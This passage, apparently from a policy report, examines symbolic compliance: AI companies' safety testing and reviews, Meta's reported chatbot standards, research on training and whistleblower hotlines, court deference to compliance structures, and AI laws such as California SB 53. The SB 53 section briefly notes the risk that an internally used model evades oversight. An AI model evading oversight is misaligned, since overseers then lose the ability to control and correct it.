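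An outside check of procedures, such as Anthropic's yearly review, would not catch a perfectly run test that measures the wrong thing. Moral licensing is another risk, because engineers who know that a safety team will test the model may look less hard for problems themselves. The evidence for this effect comes from banks, so it is only a possibility at AI companies.

Wijen's trade-off applies here too. A fixed threshold makes it harder for executives to explain away a bad result, but a fixed test becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI and Anthropic both give up some strictness in the hope of a better assessment, OpenAI by using "holistic judgment" and Anthropic by adopting a longer testing interval.

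A company could fix some parts of its testing process and leave others open. It might let staff replace a test whenever they find a better one, but require them to record the reason before they see the new test's result. It could also fix the time allowed for testing and the list of people who must see the scores. An auditor could check whether the company followed these rules without knowing which score is safe.

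### Meta's chatbot standards

A review can also miss its purpose when it involves no difficult measurement. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to produce false information as long as they acknowledged that it was untrue.

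According to Reuters, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often complained that product teams consulted them too late or not at all, but at Meta the people whose job was to object had apparently seen the document and approved it. The subject of children had not been overlooked either, since the standards set a limit by barring chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

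Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualizes children. He said such conversations should never have been allowed and acknowledged that enforcement had been uneven. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them but declined to share the revised document.

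If the reviewers read the passages and approved them, this is means-ends decoupling, because the company held the review it was supposed to hold and the review did not protect children. The reviewers may have been asking a narrower question, such as whether the rules exposed Meta to lawsuits, and answered it competently. If they signed the 200-page document without reading it closely, the review itself was ceremonial. Reuters' account of who approved the document doesn't show how carefully they read it. By Meta's explanation, the company had one policy on children and gave the people training its chatbots another, which is policy-practice decoupling.

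Senator Josh Hawley responded by opening an investigation the day after the document became public. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of their chatbots on children. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version with parental controls.

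## What compliance training and complaint procedures change

A company can easily show that it has trained its staff or set up a complaint hotline, because training leaves attendance records and a hotline has a phone number. Both are far older and more common than AI safety frameworks, so researchers have had time to test whether they change what people do.

### Diversity training and diversity committees

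Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, compared seven programs US employers adopted to bring more women and black people into management. They surveyed 708 private workplaces about when each program started, and matched the answers to the workforce figures employers reported to the federal government from 1971 to 2002.

Diversity training for managers did almost nothing to diversify management. After a workplace introduced it, the odds that a manager was a black woman fell by 7 percent, and the odds for white women and black men did not change significantly. Employers got better results when they made somebody responsible for progress. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds rose by 19 percent for white women, 27 percent for black women and 12 percent for black men. After a workplace appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds rose by 11 to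 14 percent for each group. Some of these gains were small in absolute terms. For example, a committee raised black women's average share of management only from 1.4 to 1.8 percent.

Diversity training did somewhat better at workplaces that also had a committee, full-time staff or an affirmative action plan. At those workplaces, modest gains for white women followed the training. Yet by 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had diversity training but fewer than 20 percent had a committee.

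Employers chose their own programs, so those that set up committees may have cared more about the result. Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between employers but not the effect of, say, a new chief executive who wants change. They looked for such effects in the two or three years before each program began, and their results barely changed. The programs also worked no better at workplaces that adopted them first. This is a little surprising, because Westphal and Zajac had found signs that early adopters of incentive plans were more sincere than late ones.

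The diversity committees seem to have achieved more than the risk committees that US law required of banks. One possible reason is that a risk committee has no way to count the crises it prevented, so its results are harder to track than the number of women in management, which a diversity committee can count every year.

### Changing attitudes without changing behavior

*The mixed effects of online diversity training* (Chang, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized experiment at a large global organization. The 3,016 employees who took part had volunteered for an hour of online training. The researchers randomly assigned them to a course on bias and stereotypes or to a similar course on listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up.

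Immediately after the course, employees who had studied bias expressed about 0.15 standard deviations more support for women. The researchers then tracked behavior over the following months through three workplace programs with no visible link to the training. Employees could invite colleagues to coffee for informal mentoring, nominate a colleague for recognition, or volunteer to speak to a new recruit. Across all employees, the training had no significant effect on how often they chose women in any of the three programs.

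Some groups did respond to the training. In the United States, it led to about one extra coffee invitation to a woman for every five women trained, mostly because trainees sought advice from senior colleagues. Attitudes generally changed most in groups that had been less supportive of women, while behavior changed most in groups that were already supportive. The attitude results may be too favorable, because employees answered the survey at the end of the course and could guess which answers the researchers wanted.

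The content of the training matters too. Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, studied 805 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. A program that teaches people to recognize harassment can increase complaints even if harassment becomes rarer, so they measured the share of women in management instead, reasoning that harassment often drives women to quit.

Training for managers, which taught them to notice harassment and step in, had the best results. At workplaces with the fewest women managers, white women in management increased by an estimated 16 percent after the training. At workplaces where women held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs, black, Hispanic and Asian American women in management increased by 14 to 16 percent. Training for all employees usually listed forbidden behavior and its punishments. After employers introduced it, the share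 of white women in management fell on average, and no group gained.

Dobbin and Kalev think the difference is that manager training treats people as allies of the victim, while employee training treats them as suspects. In laboratory studies, men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after being told what was forbidden. Bystander training, which teaches people to intervene, has had better results. Four months after one such course, US Army trainees were more likely to report having stepped in to stop sexual assault or stalking. However, this evidence is self-reported, and the share of women in management can change for reasons unrelated to harassment.

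### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Sending employees fake ones is a more objective test of training, because it records whether they click. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analyzed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health that sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. Those who clicked saw either a training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message.

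Employees in the training groups clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2 percent of employees fell for a message about resetting their Outlook password, while roughly 30 percent fell for one about vacation policy. A company that compared click rates before and after training, without a control group, could easily credit the training for a drop caused by a less convincing email.

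Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent. Those who finished an interactive session, which asked questions about an example email, were 19 percent less likely to click later than those who received interactive training but didn't finish it. People who finish a voluntary exercise may be more careful anyway, but employees who finished a page of plain advice did no better than those who closed it. This suggests that the interactive exercise itself helped.

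The hospital system also required every employee to take a longer security course once a year, and about 84 percent were up to date at any given time. Employees who had just finished the course clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The system was therefore mostly following its rule without visible benefit, which looks like means-ends decoupling, although the trial had no group that never took the annual course.

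The results come from one organization, and employees who click a link don't necessarily hand over a password. But Ho and colleagues suggest that technical protections may be a better use of money. A password manager, for example, can fill in a password only on the genuine website, so it still protects an employee who has forgotten the training.

### Calling the hotline

US law has effectively required listed companies to offer an anonymous channel for accounting complaints since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested these hotlines by sending nearly 250 companies four questions about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. One-fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong website, and about 10 percent did not respond promptly.

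An earlier version of the study, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), describes some of the obstacles. One company's "anonymous" email hotline accepted messages only from identifiable company accounts. At another, the employee who answered the phone told the caller they had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

Thirteen percent of the companies discouraged anonymous reports in their codes of conduct, and this was more common at companies with several recent regulatory violations. The companies that did this may have wanted fewer reports, or just reports that were easier to investigate. Broken hotlines, however, were more common at companies that seemed likely to have good financial controls, so neglect is probably a better explanation for them than a wish to hide misconduct.

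The study is fairly reassuring about whether large companies answer, but a company can answer without investigating. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, whose hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated them adequately. In one case, staff had called at least seven times over two years about a scheme that eventually cost the company more than $100,000. Acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

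### What happens to people who complain

A working hotline can still harm the people who use it. In a survey of US federal workers that Dobbin and Kalev cite, 66 percent of women who filed complaints faced retaliation. Other studies found that complaints rarely led employers to move or remove the harasser, and that women who filed them had worse careers and health afterward than women who kept quiet. Women who complained may have suffered worse harassment to begin with, so this comparison probably overstates the harm done by complaining.

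By 2002, 98 percent of the workplaces in Dobbin and Kalev's study had a formal grievance procedure for sexual harassment, which the Supreme Court had endorsed in 1998. After employers introduced one, the share of Asian American women in management fell on average, and the shares of other groups did not change significantly. The shares of black and Hispanic women also fell at workplaces with the fewest women managers, while the share of Hispanic women rose at workplaces with the most. Training managers helped in other ways but did not improve the effect of the procedures.

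### Companies with more reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, give a much more favorable picture. They analyzed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

The effects were modest in the first year. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 3.8 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1 percent less in total settlements the following year. NAVEX's *Strength in Numbers* gives three-year figures of 6.9 and 20.4 percent. NAVEX sells reporting systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result.

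The study cannot show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies where staff trust their managers may receive more reports and also have less misconduct. A company could also face fewer lawsuits because it settles complaints quietly, or because lawyers see less chance of winning against an employer with a complaint procedure.

Still, the findings are compatible, because Dobbin and Kalev studied what happened after an employer created a procedure, while Stubben and Welch studied how much employees used one. The bank studies disagreed for a similar reason. The two hotline studies also measured different benefits, and a procedure can save a company from an expensive lawsuit while leaving the person who complained worse off.

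Some hotline reports do change decisions at the top. According to The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025), a hotline tip at the chemical company Chemours led to the departure of the chief executive and the chief financial officer, followed by investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice. In that case, at least, the hotline was a substantive structure.

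### Features of the tools that worked

The best-supported feature is a person or group responsible for a measured result. In Kalev and colleagues' study, this helped directly and made training more useful. Bank risk officers also had responsibility, but there was much less agreement about what result they were responsible for.

Training seems to work better when it gives people something to do and they have the standing to do it. A manager who learns to spot harassment can step in the next day, while an employee who reads a list of prohibitions mainly learns what not to get caught doing. The interactive phishing exercises suggest that practice also helps, but only for people who finish it. Requiring everyone to finish may not solve this, since the hospital system's annual course was compulsory and had no visible effect.

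The evidence on how to design complaint channels is weaker. Dobbin and Kalev recommend alternatives to formal grievances, such as an independent ombudsperson who listens in confidence and explains the options. Some online systems let a victim write a report and hold it back until someone else accuses the same person. These ideas address the fear of retaliation, but Dobbin and Kalev did not test them.

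A channel should probably also accept reports from people who only heard about a problem. Stubben, Burris and colleagues found in *Not just hearsay and rumor* that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. So a coworker may be able to report a problem for someone who is afraid to.

### Safety reporting at AI companies

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Anthropic's channel for raising concerns is part of its safety policy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The act covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who hears about a skipped test might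 not qualify.

Little is public about how staff used these channels in 2025 and 2026. The published rules don't show how many reports staff made, how many concerned severe risks, or what the companies changed in response, so any judgment about whether the channels work rests mostly on evidence from other industries.

That evidence suggests that safety reports will be rare even where a channel works well. The median organization in NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, a record. At that rate, a developer with 3,000 employees would receive about 50 reports a year. Most would probably concern personnel matters, which made up 55 percent of the reports in Stubben and Welch's data. Accounting, the subject for which Congress required the channels, made up 0.7 percent. If reports of safety breaches were equally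 rare, the developer would receive one about every three years. A board that hears of no safety reports for a year therefore cannot tell whether employees had nothing to report or were afraid to report it.

The board would learn more from a test like Soltes's. An outside reviewer could send a realistic question through the channel, such as whether a team may launch a model after testing an earlier version of it, and record who answers, how quickly and whether the answer is right. Anthropic could easily include such a question in the yearly outside check of its procedures.

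Retaliation is harder to test for. Anonymity may offer little protection in AI safety work, because perhaps five people know how a particular test went, and a detailed report could reveal which of them wrote it. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also depended on the goodwill of the product teams they might have had to report. Most people seem to raise concerns with their employer first. According to Soltes, 83 percent of those who took allegations to the SEC's whistleblower hotline had already raised them internally. People whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to go to the SEC, so this figure doesn't show that internal channels usually fail.

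AI companies can also train directors in their fiduciary duties, the legal duties to act carefully and loyally. At a company with a public mission, this training could cover what directors should do when safety conflicts with revenue. None of the studies described here tested such training. Like the managers in Dobbin and Kalev's study, directors have the power to intervene, so training might have more effect on them than on ordinary employees. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that it would mainly affect directors who already took safety seriously.

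A course that made directors practice a difficult decision, such as whether to delay a launch when test results are incomplete, would probably be more useful than a lecture on the law. But it would not have helped the imaginary company's safety committee much, because the committee heard about the launch too late.

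## How courts and prosecutors come to accept structures as proof of compliance

By 2002, almost every workplace in Dobbin and Kalev's study had a grievance procedure for sexual harassment, although the procedures had done little for women in management. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), a review of Lauren Edelman's book *Working Law*, Dobbin wrote that such measures are sustained by "evidence that they work in court". Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar, spent decades studying how this came about. She called the process legal endogeneity because the meaning of compliance comes from the organizations that the law is supposed to regulate.

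### From a vague law to a standard defense

The process starts with an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employers from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, but gave them little guidance on how to comply. It did not require grievance procedures, which let employees appeal a manager's decision to someone else in the company. Unions had long bargained for these procedures. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, asked why employers were also extending them to nonunion workers, which neither a direct government mandate nor union demands could explain. She argued that the new laws had changed what people expected of a fair employer.

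Most managers learned about the law from lawyers, consultants and personnel specialists, who had a commercial reason to make the legal danger sound large because they also sold protection against it. For example, *Legal Endogeneity and the Limits of Equal Opportunity* (Edelman, 2004) reports that personnel journals repeatedly described half a million dollars as a typical jury award for wrongful dismissal. Edelman and two colleagues found that the median was $93,750 in California and $100,000 in Michigan, the two states where courts were most sympathetic to this kind of claim. The exaggeration seemed to increase with distance from the courts, since managers who wrote for these journals overstated the threat more than lawyers did.

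Employers then looked for a way to show that they took the law seriously, and many copied the government by writing rules that resembled statutes and setting up grievance procedures that resembled courts. Few created a procedure for discrimination complaints in the first years after 1964, but adoption rose sharply in the mid-1970s. Edelman thinks the early adopters were more often making a calculated bid for legitimacy, and that many later ones saw the procedure as part of running a proper company.

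Suppose a woman uses her company's complaint procedure to report that her supervisor keeps promoting less qualified men. Edelman and her colleagues found that complaint handlers tended to treat such cases as poor management or personality clashes, and to offer training, counseling or a transfer. These remedies often resolved the complaint, and the woman might be happier in another department. But nobody would have decided whether her employer had broken the law, and her coworkers might conclude that their own problems were not legal ones either.

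If she sues anyway, the employer's lawyers can argue that a company with a fair complaint procedure is unlikely to discriminate, or that she should have used the procedure before going to court. According to Dobbin, judges at first mentioned this argument only occasionally. Later some treated the procedure as relevant but not enough to clear the employer, and in 1998 the Supreme Court accepted it as part of a formal defense. This gave employers without a procedure a good legal reason to create one.

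### The 1998 rulings on harassment

The Supreme Court had refused to go this far in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986). The bank argued that it could not be liable for a supervisor's harassment because the employee had not used its grievance procedure. The Court replied that the existence of a procedure alone did not settle the matter, and noted that this one apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused.

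In June 1998 the Court ruled in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that an employer is generally responsible for harassment by a supervisor. But if the harassment did not lead to a firing, demotion or similar decision, the employer can defend itself by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint procedure or otherwise avoid the harm.

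The Court did not tell judges to accept every procedure an employer showed them. It held that Boca Raton had not taken reasonable care, because the city had never given its anti-harassment policy to the lifeguards who needed it, and the policy did not assure them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. Ellerth, a saleswoman, knew about her company's policy and had not complained to anyone in authority, so the Court let the company try to prove its defense.

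Lower courts could apply the test much more loosely. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a federal trial court in New York considered a harassment policy that told the employee to report to her immediate supervisor, again the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. She testified that she and several coworkers were too frightened to use it. The court acknowledged the defects but ruled for the employer in 2000, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

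Requiring an employee to use the procedure also puts her in a difficult position. If she complains, she may face retaliation, as most of the women did in the survey of federal workers that Dobbin and Kalev cited. If she waits for fear of retaliation, she may lose her case.

### Counting deference in a thousand opinions

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how common this reasoning was in 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The team searched the legal database Westlaw for every district and circuit court decision under five civil rights statutes and found more than 51,000. They put the decisions of each type of court in chronological order and took every fiftieth one. If it did not rule on the merits of a discrimination claim, they took the next one that did.

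Law students with at least 100 hours of training read the opinions and looked for 45 kinds of structure, including anti-discrimination policies, employee handbooks and layoff plans. They recorded how far each judge relied on a structure. If a judge merely noted that a company had a grievance procedure, for example, they counted that as a reference. They counted the procedure as relevant if the judge also treated it as bearing on whether the company discriminated, and as receiving judicial deference if the judge went further and took it as a sign that the company did not discriminate, without seriously examining whether it worked.

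Judges who deferred to a structure usually said nothing about its quality. In a 1984 case, a hospital said it had dismissed a man as part of a workforce reduction, although he was the only person it let go. The appeals court counted it against him that he had not filed a grievance, even though the personnel director had told him that filing one would be "useless". Other judges called a structure adequate while describing facts that plainly showed it was not. Some admitted that a structure was inadequate and relied on it anyway, as in the Baccarat case.

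The coders recorded scrutiny instead of deference if a judge looked even briefly at whether a structure worked. In a 1986 case, for example, a Mississippi power company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives together. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman won. The study does not assess whether judges who examined a structure reached the right conclusion, so it probably understates how often bad structures impressed judges.

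District court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20 to 30 percent of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35 percent by 1999. Circuit court judges never did so before 1980, but did in almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s. Most of the increase therefore came before the 1998 rulings in *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, which fits Edelman's theory that judges gradually come to accept what employers already do. Judges also deferred more often in cases about unequal treatment than in the harassment cases to which those rulings applied.

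Judges were most likely to defer to an employer's compliance structures when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the case turned on something nobody could observe, such as the employer's motive. Judges face a similar temptation when deciding whether an AI developer took reasonable care with a model. A judge who can't evaluate a test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons may rely instead on the fact that the company has a safety committee.

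*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined who won in the same opinions. Plaintiffs won at least something in 43 percent of them. Each structure a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds of even a partial win, which would lower a 43 percent chance to about 20 percent. If the judge instead examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would be about 19 percent. An employer thus gained almost as much from an unexamined structure as from one found adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

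Liberal judges generally ruled for plaintiffs more often, but deference hurt plaintiffs more when the judge was liberal. The study estimated that deference to one structure cut a plaintiff's odds by about 80 percent before a fairly liberal judge and by about half before an equally conservative one. Krieger and colleagues suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by anything resembling due process.

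These figures don't show that deference decided the cases. A judge may reach a conclusion on other grounds and mention the grievance procedure afterward to support it. To test this, Krieger and colleagues compared opinions by the same judge and found that plaintiffs still did worse in those with deference. They also looked only at cases of unequal treatment in which the employer had asked to win without a trial. Judges may not draw inferences against the employee at that stage, so a judge who only wanted to justify a decision would have reason not to cite the procedure. The association between deference and worse outcomes for plaintiffs was just as strong in these cases.

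This makes a deliberate pretext less likely but doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. If an employee's evidence is weak, or if her lawyer never challenges the grievance procedure, the judge has little reason to examine it and she will probably lose anyway. The researchers controlled for the type of claim, the plaintiff's occupation and the involvement of public interest lawyers, but they had no independent measure of each claim's strength.

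Similar reasoning reached the Supreme Court after the sample ended. *Policies in Practice*, an article in the sociology magazine Contexts, describes a March 2011 hearing in a case against Walmart, where Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether women could sue as a group over managers' discretion at a company with a clear policy of equal treatment. When the Court rejected the women's class action that June, the majority noted that Walmart's announced policy forbade sex discrimination.

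### Disputes that never reach an opinion

Most discrimination complaints end before a judge writes an opinion, because the employee gives up or the parties settle. Krieger and colleagues reply that they were studying how judges reason, so their sample only has to represent opinions. That is a fair answer for the finding that judges often deferred, but a weaker one for the trend over time and the effect on employees, because the mix of disputes that reach an opinion can change.

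If employers with obviously useless procedures learned to settle quickly, the remaining cases would involve better procedures. Judges would have less reason to question these, so deference would increase even if no judge became more trusting. Jury trials could also have distorted the record. Since 1991, plaintiffs alleging intentional discrimination under the 1964 Act have had the right to request a jury. A jury can find for an employee without anyone writing an opinion on the merits, while a judge who ends a case before trial normally explains why. Opinions from the 1990s may therefore overrepresent employers' victories.

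The selection of cases can also hide the influence of structures. Krieger and colleagues point out that a lawyer may discourage an employee from suing for harassment because she never used the internal procedure. Dobbin reports that, in Edelman's data, plaintiffs' lawyers advised clients to drop their suits when employers produced sham diversity programs. Employees who give up their claims for these reasons don't appear in the sample, even though a structure affected the outcome without a judge examining it. The researchers therefore consider their estimates of that influence conservative.

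It is hard to say which effect is larger. Settlements cannot explain the reasoning in opinions like the one in the Baccarat case, so those opinions are good evidence that judges accepted structures without checking them. There is less evidence about how many employees lost cases they should have won. Many federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, which would allow a better test. Researchers could follow every lawsuit from filing, including those that settled, and compare plaintiffs whose judges habitually deferred to structures with plaintiffs whose judges did not.

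### What directors have to watch

Shareholders who sue a company's directors after a disaster face a similar problem, because the directors can usually point to some compliance system. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, including Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company.

Caremark was a health care company that paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors. In 1996 the judge William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit and wrote in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting to them on whether it is obeying the law. Allen required a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight for liability and called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

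Under the standard Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006, directors breach their duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or set one up and then consciously fail to watch it. Because both failures require bad faith, directors who honestly rely on a poor system are not liable. For more than a decade, boards won most of these cases early by showing they had some system in place.

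*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it harder for companies to rely on structures as proof of compliance. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company said that it followed food safety regulations, had manuals for its staff and arranged inspections. But according to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received alarming test results that did not appear in the board's minutes. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that nominal compliance by managers did not show that the directors were monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

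In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had an audit committee responsible for general risk, and managers sometimes mentioned safety in their reports. The court ruled that this was not enough to dismiss the case at the pleading stage, because nobody on the board was specifically responsible for aircraft safety and managers decided what to tell the directors. It also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a clear warning by treating the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Blue Bell's directors settled for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, both without a finding of liability. Insurers paid most or all of the Boeing settlement.

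These rulings moved the inquiry from what the company had on paper to what its directors did. They could still encourage symbolic compliance, because the obvious way to avoid Boeing's problem is to create a safety committee, schedule regular meetings and keep minutes. A court would probably accept that the imaginary AI company had a reporting system, even though its committee hears about a launch only three days beforehand. Shareholders would need evidence that the directors either knew the briefings were useless or disregarded a serious warning.

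Evidence of whether a board's oversight works in practice has become harder to get. The shareholders in the Boeing case had used their right to inspect company records, and their complaint quoted directors' emails. In March 2025 Delaware limited inspections mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations, with narrow exceptions. Minutes can show that a committee met, but not whether anyone expected it to change a decision. However, a Delaware court ruled in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight within their own areas. The same reasoning could apply to an executive in charge of AI safety.

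### Credit for a compliance program

Criminal law rewards compliance programs more directly. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which took effect in 1991, the judge calculates a culpability score that starts at five points, and an effective compliance program can remove three. If nothing else changes the score, a company facing a fine of $10 million to $20 million would face $4 million to $8 million instead.

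Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, criticized this approach in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). She noted that US law reduced liability for companies with internal compliance structures in many areas, including employment, environmental and securities law, with little evidence that the structures prevented misconduct. A company can easily copy the features of a good program, such as a code of ethics and a training course, and a court will struggle to tell the copy from a program that works. Krawiec expected companies to break the law more than they would under full liability, and to spend money on programs that did not work.

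Like Edelman, Krawiec emphasized the professionals who benefit. She argued that legislators often leave a law incomplete and that companies, lawyers and consultants fill in the details later, in effect negotiating it a second time. Employees and the public have much less influence at this stage. Her remedy was to give companies less credit for their structures and hold them responsible for the harm itself. The main counterargument is that a company will be reluctant to look for wrongdoing if anything it finds can only increase its punishment. A legal reward gives it some reason to investigate.

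Judges have hardly ever given the sentencing reduction. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of nearly 5,000 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received it. This figure may understate deference to compliance programs, because prosecutors also consider a company's program when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company with an impressive program may never reach sentencing. If prosecutors mistakenly credit a cosmetic program, they do so in a private meeting with defense lawyers, which produces no judicial opinion for researchers to study.

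### Prosecutors' three questions

The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) is meant to help prosecutors tell whether a compliance program works or only appears to. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, has enough resources and authority to function, and works in practice. They judge it both at the time of the offense and when they decide on charges, so a company can earn credit by fixing a bad program after it is caught.

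To judge the design, prosecutors look at whether the company understood its own risks and built the program around them. Their questions about resources include how senior the compliance staff are, whether those staff can reach the board directly, and whether the company spends far less on technology for compliance than for its business. To learn whether the program works, they examine how the company investigated misconduct, whether it found the underlying cause, and what it changed. The department revised the guidance in September 2024 to cover, among other things, how companies manage the risks of using AI.

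These questions would have revealed that employees in the Baccarat case were afraid to use the complaint procedure. At the imaginary AI company, they would lead a prosecutor to the six days of testing and the lack of power to delay the launch. But the answers come largely from the company and its lawyers, who know the questions in advance. A company can prepare a record of investigations and corrective measures just as it can prepare a code of ethics, although a convincing false record takes more effort.

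Prosecutors also compare companies with their peers. A July 2026 commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), says they consider whether a company has learned from misconduct elsewhere in its industry. This discourages companies from leaving an old program unchanged. But if every company in the industry has the same weak safeguard, the comparison may make it look reasonable, which is how grievance procedures gained their standing.

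The rules on corporate charges have changed more than the three questions. In March 2026 the Justice Department extended a Criminal Division policy, revised in May 2025, to all corporate crime except antitrust cases, according to a department statement quoted in Mondaq's *One Policy for All*. A company that reports its own misconduct may avoid charges or pay much less. If it also cooperates fully, prosecutors will not require an outside monitor, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). The department still expects companies to find the root causes of misconduct and run effective programs, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

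Self-reporting is valuable because it reveals offenses that prosecutors might never have discovered. In exchange, prosecutors give up monitors, one of the few ways to check a compliance program over time. A prosecutor deciding on charges mostly sees the program when the company has prepared it most carefully, while a monitor can spend years inside the company and see whether staff follow the new rules after the case is over.

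In October 2026 the department also issued a memo for its new Fraud Division. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reports that prosecutors there must follow the wider corporate policies. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that they must also give great weight to a new list of factors, including whether a case involves government programs or threats to national security. Either factor could apply to a developer that misled a government customer about its safety tests.

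On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence". According to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026), the department uses this term for advanced AI in general, not only for machines that surpass humans. The guidance gives AI developers a new reason to document their safety work, but it applies only when prosecutors suspect a crime. Skipping a safety test is not usually a crime in itself, though lying to investors about the test may be.

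## AI laws that hold companies to rules they wrote themselves

Edelman found that judges took decades to start treating employers' own procedures as a sign of lawful conduct, but the first laws on advanced AI relied on company rules from the beginning. In California and New York, large developers must write and publish a safety framework, and a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law. The legislatures took this idea from the industry. Both laws include a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice.

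### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a framework from developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also describe its approach to outside testers, to protecting unreleased models from theft, and to the risk that a model used internally evades oversight.

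The act sets no threshold, minimum test or required safeguard, and each specific promise a developer makes adds to its legal risk. Suppose one developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for three weeks before release, and another writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. If both then launch after six days of in-house testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably has not.

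A developer can also change its promises, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, the first developer could drop its three-week rule on May 31, launch on June 1 and publish the change and its justification at the end of June.

A developer also breaks the law if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The act exempts such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't assign any agency to check whether staff follow the framework. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use, but the act exempts both from public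 records requests.

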